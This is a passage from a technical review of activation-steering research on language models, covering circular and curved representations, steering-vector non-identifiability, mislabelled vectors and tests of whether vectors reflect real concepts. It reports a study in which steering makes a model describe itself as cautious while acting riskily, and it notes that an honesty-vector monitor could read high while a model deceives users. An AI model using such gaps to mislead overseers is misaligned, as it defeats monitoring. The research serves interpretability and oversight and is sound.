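The same approach worked for surfaces. In one test, the researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and prompted the model with a random walk between neighbouring squares. They fitted a curved sheet to the resulting activations. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the row of the predicted word but barely changed its column.

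The researchers also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Steering in a straight line between two positions blurred the car, while steering along the curve moved it smoothly uphill. Distances along the activation and behaviour curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But the researchers calculated the "behaviour" probabilities from the activations, so the frames are better evidence than the correlation.

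### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A spline fills the gaps between the points it passes through, whether or not the model uses the positions in between. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that these positions are meaningful. In Mistral 7B, "very early on" a given day shifted the activation towards the previous day, and "very late on" shifted it towards the next.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this more thoroughly in *Spokes, not a Ring* and concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. They fitted the same kind of spline in Llama 3.1 8B but steered at layer 2, before most of the computation. Equal steps round the ring then had little effect near each day and a large effect between days, so the output changed in jumps. Steering at layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had worked, changed the output more smoothly, because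 a small change in the activation that close to the output translates fairly directly into a small change in the probabilities.

Next they looked for anything that might lie between the days on the ring. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees round the ring, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. When a prompt asked for the hour of a train, steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Steering equally far along a separate early–late direction changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but along that direction rather than on the ring.

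When a prompt left two days possible, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved from one day straight towards the centre of the circle. These prompts therefore did not fill the gaps between days either. When both days were equally likely, the activation was 21–27% closer to the centre than when one day was certain. Such prompts can thus move activations inside the circle, although by a different route from straight steering.

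Activations from natural text at first seemed to be spread all over the plane. To find out why, the researchers took web excerpts that ended in a weekday and made six more versions of each, one for every other day. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven activations together. Once the researchers subtracted this shared shift, the activations formed seven clusters with few activations between them.

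Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations. Part of the step-like pattern also comes from the weekday tokens in the output. Weekdays may be an unusually poor place to look for a continuous curve, because there are only seven of them.

Quantities that vary continuously are a better place to look for curves. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), for instance, examines a model's beliefs about numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and reports steering the believed average from 300 towards 700. Steering in a straight line had spread the predictions too widely by the time their average reached 500, while steering along the curve kept roughly the right spread. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) likewise found that names of colours and descriptions of temperature changed smoothly when researchers steered along fitted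 curves.

Models can also represent curved surfaces. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, recovered a spherical map of the night sky from most of the open models they tested, which had around 100 billion parameters. The best maps placed objects with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees.

Even when a model represents a concept on a real circle, it may not use the circle to calculate. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating August halfway round the circle of months. It does the addition at layer 18, using the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about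 months, the model tended to answer "February".

The model does use circles to add, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 12. The circle for the answer appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28, by which point the model has finished the sum, so manifold steering there changes the answer rather than the calculation that produced it.

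### A cylinder around each prompt

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes a geometric explanation other than curvature for why a steering vector can work on one prompt and fail on the next. Under this hypothesis, every concept is still a straight direction, but unrelated concepts need not be perpendicular.

For a given prompt, the ideal edit is the difference between the current activation and the activation for a fluent answer that expresses the concept. This difference gives the direction of the cylinder's central axis. A real steering vector comes from many other prompts, so it also has a part perpendicular to the axis. Gao and colleagues summarise the most important perpendicular directions with a plane. In some sectors of this plane, called sensitive sectors, the perpendicular part helps bring out the concept.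 Elsewhere it strengthens competing concepts, which delay or suppress the target concept.

Suppose the axis for a prompt is (1,0,0) and the sensitive sector lies around (0,1,0). The steering vector (0.8,0.6,0) then brings out the concept easily and (0.8,−0.6,0) does not, even though both have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the axis. For another prompt with the same axis, the sensitive sector may lie on the opposite side.

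Two prompts can share an axis but have different sectors because a model has more concepts than dimensions. Suppose three concepts in two dimensions have the directions (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8). A difference of (0.6,0.8) could come from the third concept alone, or from 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. Gao and colleagues prove that, as a result, the axis and the steering vector are enough to determine the size of the vector's perpendicular part, but not whether the vector falls in a sensitive sector.

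The researchers tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. When they shrank the perpendicular part of the steering vector, the concept appeared only at greater strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. For individual prompts, they mapped how easily the model produced a target sentence when pushed in different directions around the axis. The helpful and unhelpful regions stayed in roughly the same places as the push along the axis grew.

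They also compared pairs of prompts. If the axis determined the sensitive sector, prompts with similar axes should need similar steering strengths. The correlation was −0.034, effectively zero. This fits the hypothesis, but it is weak support for sectors specifically, because it would fit any theory in which something besides the axis matters. The maps are better evidence because they show stable sectors, which are not guaranteed by the fact that any vector can be split into a part along an axis and a part perpendicular to it.

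*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) concludes that the average effects of steering are reliable but the outcome for a single prompt is not. Its theorem supports a narrower claim, about predictions made from the axis and the steering vector alone. Someone who also knew the prompt's full activation and the later layers' weights could compute the outcome. Knowing the axis doesn't solve the practical problem, because the researchers found it by running the model on the same prompt with an added instruction to express the concept, and a developer who has such an instruction could use it instead of steering.

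### Curves for traits and personas

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) also applies curved steering to behaviours with no known order. It uses a version of principal component analysis that also includes squares and products of the coordinates, and sometimes cubes. The method takes a straight step in this larger space, converts the result back to an ordinary activation, and restores whatever the components left out. The same step then has different effects on different activations. For example, raising x² by 1 moves x from 0 to 1, but only from 3 to 3.16.

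They compared this method with adding a difference of means in two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The first four rows of the table give the largest rise in the probability of choosing the target answer to a multiple-choice question, in percentage points. The last four give the rise in a judge's score (out of 100) for open-ended answers.

| Behaviour | Llama, straight | Llama, curved | Phi, straight | Phi, curved |
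|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

The curved method beat straight steering on most of the multiple-choice tests, but straight steering was far better at making Llama funny or rude. The curved method's large gains on Phi may partly reflect a weak baseline, since the straight vector barely affected Phi's multiple-choice answers. The gains may also come from adjusting the size of the push to each activation rather than from curvature. Feedback controllers make such adjustments too, and these can help even along a fixed direction.

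Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, studied whole characters instead of single traits. They gave three models about 2,000 personas, such as a conflict-averse paediatrician, and averaged each persona's activations over 40 questions. These averages varied along roughly 15 to 23 dimensions. They then linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and measured distances along the links, so the path between two personas stays close to real ones.

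They tested these distances by using them to predict which of two personas would behave more like a third. In Llama 3.1 8B, straight-line distance was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving more weight to directions in which personas rarely differ raised this to 64.3%. Following the links without that weighting gave 65.8%, and doing both gave 68.2%. Some of the gain therefore comes from the weighting, which rescales the space without curving it.

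Xu and colleagues also steered models from one persona to another. For the quarter of persona pairs whose curved and straight paths differed most, the curved path gave more consistent intermediate characters. In Llama, its coherence score was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the straight path. Where the surface was nearly flat, the two methods performed about equally.

Steering in a straight line can work even when concepts lie on a circle. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found that emotion vectors form a circle in a plane with one axis from unpleasant to pleasant and another from calm to excited. Steering along either axis steadily changed the emotional tone of the text, and also changed how often the models refused requests or flattered the user. A developer who wants more pleasant text therefore only needs the first axis, though a curve is useful for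 moving from one emotion to the next around the circle.

### Does flat geometry cause steering's failures?

Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that steering is brittle, produces incoherent text and has side effects because it treats a curved space as flat. They argue that researchers should look for the right geometry instead of the right direction. The circle of weekdays shows how this could happen, because the differences for "one day later" point in every direction and average to zero. Braun and colleagues found that steering works worst for behaviours whose paired differences point in different directions. But confounded examples or several unrelated versions of a behaviour would also produce such differences, so they alone are not evidence of a curve.

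Better training also greatly raised the AxBench scores of vectors trained to imitate a response, even though the old and new versions both add a fixed direction to the activations. Poor estimates of that direction must therefore explain a large part of the old vectors' failures, whatever the shape of the space.

The evidence for manifold steering comes from tasks with known, ordered answers that appear as the next token. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested it on refusal, sycophancy, persuasion, or behaviour that develops over a whole reply. To use their method, a researcher needs labelled examples of each value, must know the order of the values, and must decide whether the curve closes into a loop.

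Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, remove some of these requirements. They train a network to place activations close together when those activations lead to similar output probabilities, then use the network to find a path. The method needs no labelled prompts or order, but it does need a list of the possible answer tokens. Its outputs were more natural than the spline's for weekdays and months, but less natural for letters and ages.

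In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) derive the geometry from the softmax function instead of fitting a curve. They prove that their method changes a chosen concept while changing others as little as possible. The proof, like the theory behind the causal inner product, does not cover the earlier layers, where most steering takes place.

Neither method shows what curve honesty or politeness would lie on. A researcher could rate replies for politeness from 1 to 10, average the activations at each rating, and draw a spline through the ten points. Confounding is a risk here too, since the spline might bend only because the politest and rudest replies are longer than the rest. A curve for honesty would be even harder to find, because lying, bluffing and leaving out an awkward fact are different acts rather than different amounts of one quantity. Before steering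 along such a curve, a researcher would have to do what Gupta and colleagues did for weekdays, and check that natural replies produce activations between the fitted points and that moving an activation to those positions produces intermediate behaviour.

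## Does successful steering show how the model represents a concept?

Successful steering shows that adding a vector can cause a behaviour, but not that the model uses that vector when it produces the behaviour unaided. For example, if adding a vector v makes a model's replies more polite, this does not establish that v is the model's representation of politeness. A very different vector might have worked just as well, and v might have a different effect at another strength or represent something that merely tends to accompany politeness.

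*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) calls such a vector a "control handle" and distinguishes it from a variable that the model uses to compute its output. The paper's pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could lead readers to expect stronger evidence than the method provides. The exact share depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

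### Different vectors with the same effect

Let J be the Jacobian of the next-token scores with respect to an activation vector. To first order, adding v changes the scores by Jv. If there is a vector n for which Jn = 0, then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so v and v + n have the same first-order effect. The same is true of v plus any multiple of n, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors. For example, suppose that an activation has two coordinates and that a single score depends on their sum, so J = (1,1). The vector n = (−1,1) has no effect, because its entries cancel. Adding it to v = (1,0) gives (0,1), which is perpendicular to v but raises the score by exactly as much.

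In a real model, J differs from prompt to prompt, so n must have no effect on any prompt. A language model also has many more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its activations, so there may be no nonzero vector that J sends exactly to zero, only vectors with very small effects.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make this argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* and test it on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They built difference-of-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, each from 50 pairs of prompts. They then steered with each vector v alone and with v plus a random perpendicular vector of length 1, and had classifiers score the replies to 100 new prompts. Across ten random vectors per trait, the two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Researchers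 conventionally treat differences below 0.2 as negligible.

This result shows that v is not unique, but v may still be meaningful. If later layers use only the first coordinate, (1,0) and (1,5) steer equally well, and the coordinate they share produces the entire effect. The added vectors may also have been too short to noticeably change the steering effect. If v has a length of 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees.

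The researchers also made the perpendicular vector as long as v and measured how far each vector moved the next-token scores. In Qwen, the perpendicular vector moved them 85% to 105% as far as v did, and in Llama 54% to 84% as far. Later layers therefore responded to the perpendicular vectors. The two interventions were not equivalent, even if the trait classifiers could not distinguish their outputs.

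Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the scores further than adding the perpendicular vector, which moved them only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far. But replacing v with a perpendicular vector of equal length makes a change √2 times as long as adding one does. So the ratio would be about 0.71 even if the model responded equally to every direction, and Qwen's ratios were all between 0.67 and 0.73.

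They also compared the difference of means with the first principal component of the same activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the scores of the steered replies differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The researchers conclude that very different vectors can be equivalent. Another possibility is that neither vector had much effect at the strength tested.

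Many dissimilar steering vectors may work for the same reason. Suppose that later layers respond only to the direction u. A vector whose cosine similarity with u is 0.1 then has the same effect as u if it is ten times as long. There can be 100 mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length with this similarity to u, and their sum points exactly along u. Finding 100 perpendicular steering vectors for politeness would therefore not prove that the model has 100 representations of it. Researchers could look for a shared cause by adding the vectors and testing the sum at a suitable strength.

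### One vector with different effects

Hewitt's experiments, described earlier, raise the opposite problem. One direction steers the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. To someone who tested only one strength, it would seem to represent only that task, such as writing with negative sentiment. This result conflicts with Olah's principle of intensity as scaling. Hewitt also found two vectors whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task, which conflicts with the principle of composition as addition.

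A few ReLU neurons are enough to produce both effects. If p is the projection of an activation on some direction, the expression

ReLU(p − 1) − 2 ReLU(p − 2) + ReLU(p − 3)

equals 1 at p = 2, and 0 whenever p is at most 1 or at least 3. A network could combine four such expressions, centred on different values of p, to respond to one direction in four ways. Similarly, a neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1) outputs 0 for the vector (1,0) and 0 for (0,1), but 1 for their sum.

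One objection is that these vectors are unnatural, since gradient descent can find inputs that exploit quirks of a network, and ordinary text may never produce activations like them. Hewitt replies that an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object. Hewitt accepts that some definition of "natural" may exclude the counterexamples, and invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to provide one.

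Part of Hewitt's case is that gradient-trained vectors, such as those of Wu and colleagues, steer better than averages. That is a good reason to use them for control, but it does not make them more natural. Treating the best steering vector as the closest to the model's own representation would assume that successful steering shows how the model represents a concept, which is the question at issue.

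An edit could be defined as natural if ordinary text produces projections of that size. Suppose projections on ordinary text have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and Hewitt's four tasks appear at strengths of 5, 10, 15 and 20. None of these edits would count as natural. But many edits with averaged vectors would also fail, because researchers often steer at strengths much larger than the projections ordinary text produces. The definition would therefore protect the linear hypothesis from Hewitt's result, but it would also exclude much of the steering evidence for the hypothesis.

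Hewitt objects only to relying on linearity in general, and agrees that a network may use some directions linearly in some contexts, which is all that Smith's weak hypothesis requires. There is some evidence that adding vectors also causes problems when the vectors weren't designed to cause them. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) reports that merging the steering vectors for several behaviours into one was largely unsuccessful, while adding them separately at different places in the model was more promising.

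### Does the vector match its label?

A steering vector might have one consistent effect and still be labelled with the wrong concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors contain the concepts they are supposed to represent by breaking each vector down into sparse autoencoder features and checking whether the feature for the intended concept was among the top 20. The test covered 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B.

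The right feature appeared in the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance. If the dictionary held 16,000 features, for instance, 20 random picks would include the right one 0.125% of the time. Vectors computed by formula mostly matched features for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed behaviour the most, but they were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

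The test assumes that the autoencoder has a correct feature for each concept, which is doubtful. Many of the concepts came from AxBench's machine-written feature labels, some of which are misleading. Breaking steering vectors down into autoencoder features may also be unsuitable, because the features usually can't have negative strengths. A difference of means has a negative component for anything more common in the negative examples. Failure across all four methods could therefore be due to the features as much as the vectors.

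*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of mislabelling. It suggests that a vector for "correct answers" may instead track the probability the model assigns to an answer. Since an answer can be worded in many ways, the paper defines its probability as the total probability of all continuations that lead to it.

Researchers built a vector from correct minus wrong answers and added it to Gemma 3 4B as the model evaluated questions about social bias and safety. The vector favoured whichever answer the model had already given a higher probability, even when that answer was wrong. A vector that exaggerated existing preferences would have this effect. For example, if two answers have scores of 2 and 1, multiplying both by 1.5 widens the gap from 1 to 1.5, whichever answer is correct.

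Their probes showed a similar pattern. They trained one set only on pairs of wrong answers, labelled by which answer the model assigned a higher probability. In Qwen2.5 7B, these probes picked the correct answer to 78% of new school science questions. Picking the answer whose words had the highest average log-probability was right only 50% of the time. The training data contained no correct answers, so the probes could not have learned correctness from the labels.

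In most datasets, the answer a capable model prefers is usually correct, so a preference vector looks like a correctness vector until someone tests it on the model's mistakes. This result concerns questions with definite answers, so it has little bearing on vectors for tone or emotion. The steering evidence also comes from only one small model.

### Describing risk and taking risks

Even a test on the right concept can mislead if it measures only one way of expressing that concept. Kocielnik and colleagues compared models' answers about their own attitude to risk, given in two questionnaires, with their choices in two games of risk. They tested the nine kinds of risk-taking vector mentioned earlier, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One questionnaire measures general personality, and the other has direct questions about risky activities. In one game, the model chooses how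 many cards to turn over when some of them carry a loss. In the other, it chooses how many times to pump up a balloon that may burst.

The researchers measured each effect in standard deviations of the effects of random directions. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average for random directions. The table gives the median effects.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaire answers |
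|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 on personality, 33.4 on risk |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who like or dislike risk | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors made from descriptions of people passed the threshold in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests but in none of the 40 game tests. A researcher who tested such a vector only with a questionnaire would think they had found the model's preference for risk, even though the vector would not make the model take more risks in the games.

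The name "risk-taking" is also too broad for the vectors from the model's own choices. A vector built from one game kept only 7% of its effect when tested on the other. It may represent something closer to "turn over more cards" than a general willingness to gamble.

Instructions seemed to affect both answers and choices, but much of their effect on choices came from cues about quantity, such as requests for as many cards as possible. The researchers built 12 directions for quantity cues and other kinds of cues, and removed them from the steering vectors. The vectors from instructions then kept 32% of their effect on choices, while the vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%.

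The directions that changed answers were nearly perpendicular to those that changed choices. This is weak evidence, since random directions in these spaces are nearly perpendicular too. A better test was to take a vector that changed the model's choices and remove any component it shared with the vectors that mainly changed answers. After this removal, the vectors built from instructions or from the model's own choices kept, on average, 92% to 97% of their effect on choices.

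The researchers could also control the two separately. They combined a direction B that changes choices with a direction S that changes answers:

v = (1 − β)B + βS or v = (1 − β)B − βS

They then rescaled the result. Answers and choices moved in the same direction in 91% of cases with the plus sign, and in opposite directions in 77% of cases with the minus sign. Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make it describe itself as more cautious while it takes greater risks.

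This is strong evidence that the model's self-descriptions are not a reliable check on a behavioural vector, at least for risk-taking. But the games involve single decisions, and the researchers measured the probabilities of possible answers instead of having the model write freely. Larger models, or models carrying out long tasks, might connect their self-descriptions and choices more closely.

### What evidence would support the inference?

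No single test can establish that a vector is the model's representation of a concept, but some results would make it much more likely. One is finding both that activations have a higher projection onto the vector when the text expresses the concept, and that adding the vector to the activations makes the model produce more such text.

A vector that detects a concept can steer the model away from it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports three such vectors for each of five concepts in each of three models. Each was a difference-of-means vector built from the outputs of an individual attention head. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B gave a randomly chosen positive example a higher reading than a negative one 97% of the time, yet adding it made the model steadily less likely to choose the wealth-seeking answer.

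A thermostat shows how this could happen. Its thermometer reads high when a room is hot, but warming only the thermometer switches off the heating and makes the room colder. A head might likewise detect a concept so that later layers can suppress it, though Torop and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause. They did find that adding an inverted vector usually lowered the readings for the same concept in later heads, even before the model wrote anything. Using this drop as a warning sign, they correctly classified 81% of 90 vectors as inverted or normal.

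They used it to improve Inference-Time Intervention, a method that steers many heads at once and chooses them by how well they detect a concept. Reversing the vectors that seemed inverted improved results in 27 of 30 experiments. The researchers had searched for strong examples of inversion, so the 45 they found do not indicate how common it is. But the improvement suggests that inversion affects ordinary steering.

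Steering can also work when a simple reading method rarely finds the right answer. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested function vectors, which replace worked examples, on 12 tasks in six models. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, steering exceeded 10% accuracy even though the right answer was among the logit lens's top ten tokens less than 10% of the time at every layer. The reverse happened in only three. But the logit lens works poorly in early layers, where these vectors were most effective. A trained probe might have found the answer, so the logit lens results do not prove that the information was absent.

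In other cases, reading and writing do agree. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that, among 24 concept families, those easier to read linearly through the model's output layer were also easier to steer. Some agreement is to be expected because both measurements depend on the same unembedding matrix.

Removing the vector v tests whether the behaviour depends on it, which adding v cannot do. If v is how the model represents politeness, removing it should make polite replies less polite while leaving other abilities intact. Researchers also need to check how this removal affects the unsteered model.

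In the risk-taking study, removing the 12 cue directions from the model's activations while it answered questionnaires eliminated almost all of the steering effect, whereas removing 12 random directions left 99% of it. But removing the cue directions also changed the model's unsteered answers, so it may have damaged the model's ability to answer questionnaires instead of removing a representation of risk.

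A real representation should also work in contexts that the researcher did not use to find it. Nadaf tested this by taking function vectors from one prompt template and applying them to seven others. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at forming plurals was 85% on the original templates and 89% on the others. For translation from English to Spanish, it fell from 83% to 66%. The plural vector is therefore more likely to represent something general than the card-game vector, which hardly worked on the balloon game. However, it also faced an easier test, because templates for one task are much more alike than two games are.

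A steering vector is specific if it changes the intended concept without changing others that usually occur with it. To test a politeness vector, a researcher could check whether it also makes replies longer or more formal, and whether vectors for length and formality make replies just as polite. Comparison with random vectors rules out effects that almost any disturbance would produce, but it can't rule out the possibility that the vector acts through a closely related concept. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies the same standard to whether a model's explanations draw on the cue that led to its answer. In that paper, good results from attribution or probing did not establish this without the matching control for specificity.

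Joshi and colleagues would ideally also want interventions on the vector to combine properly with the model's other computations. For instance, adding a politeness vector and a French vector should produce polite French, and the politeness vector should still work when the subject or speaker changes.

A developer who only wants more polite replies can mostly skip this question and test the steered model's behaviour and side effects directly. The question matters more when someone uses the steering vector to monitor a model. If an "honesty" vector affects only how the model describes itself, its readings could stay high while the model deceives a user.
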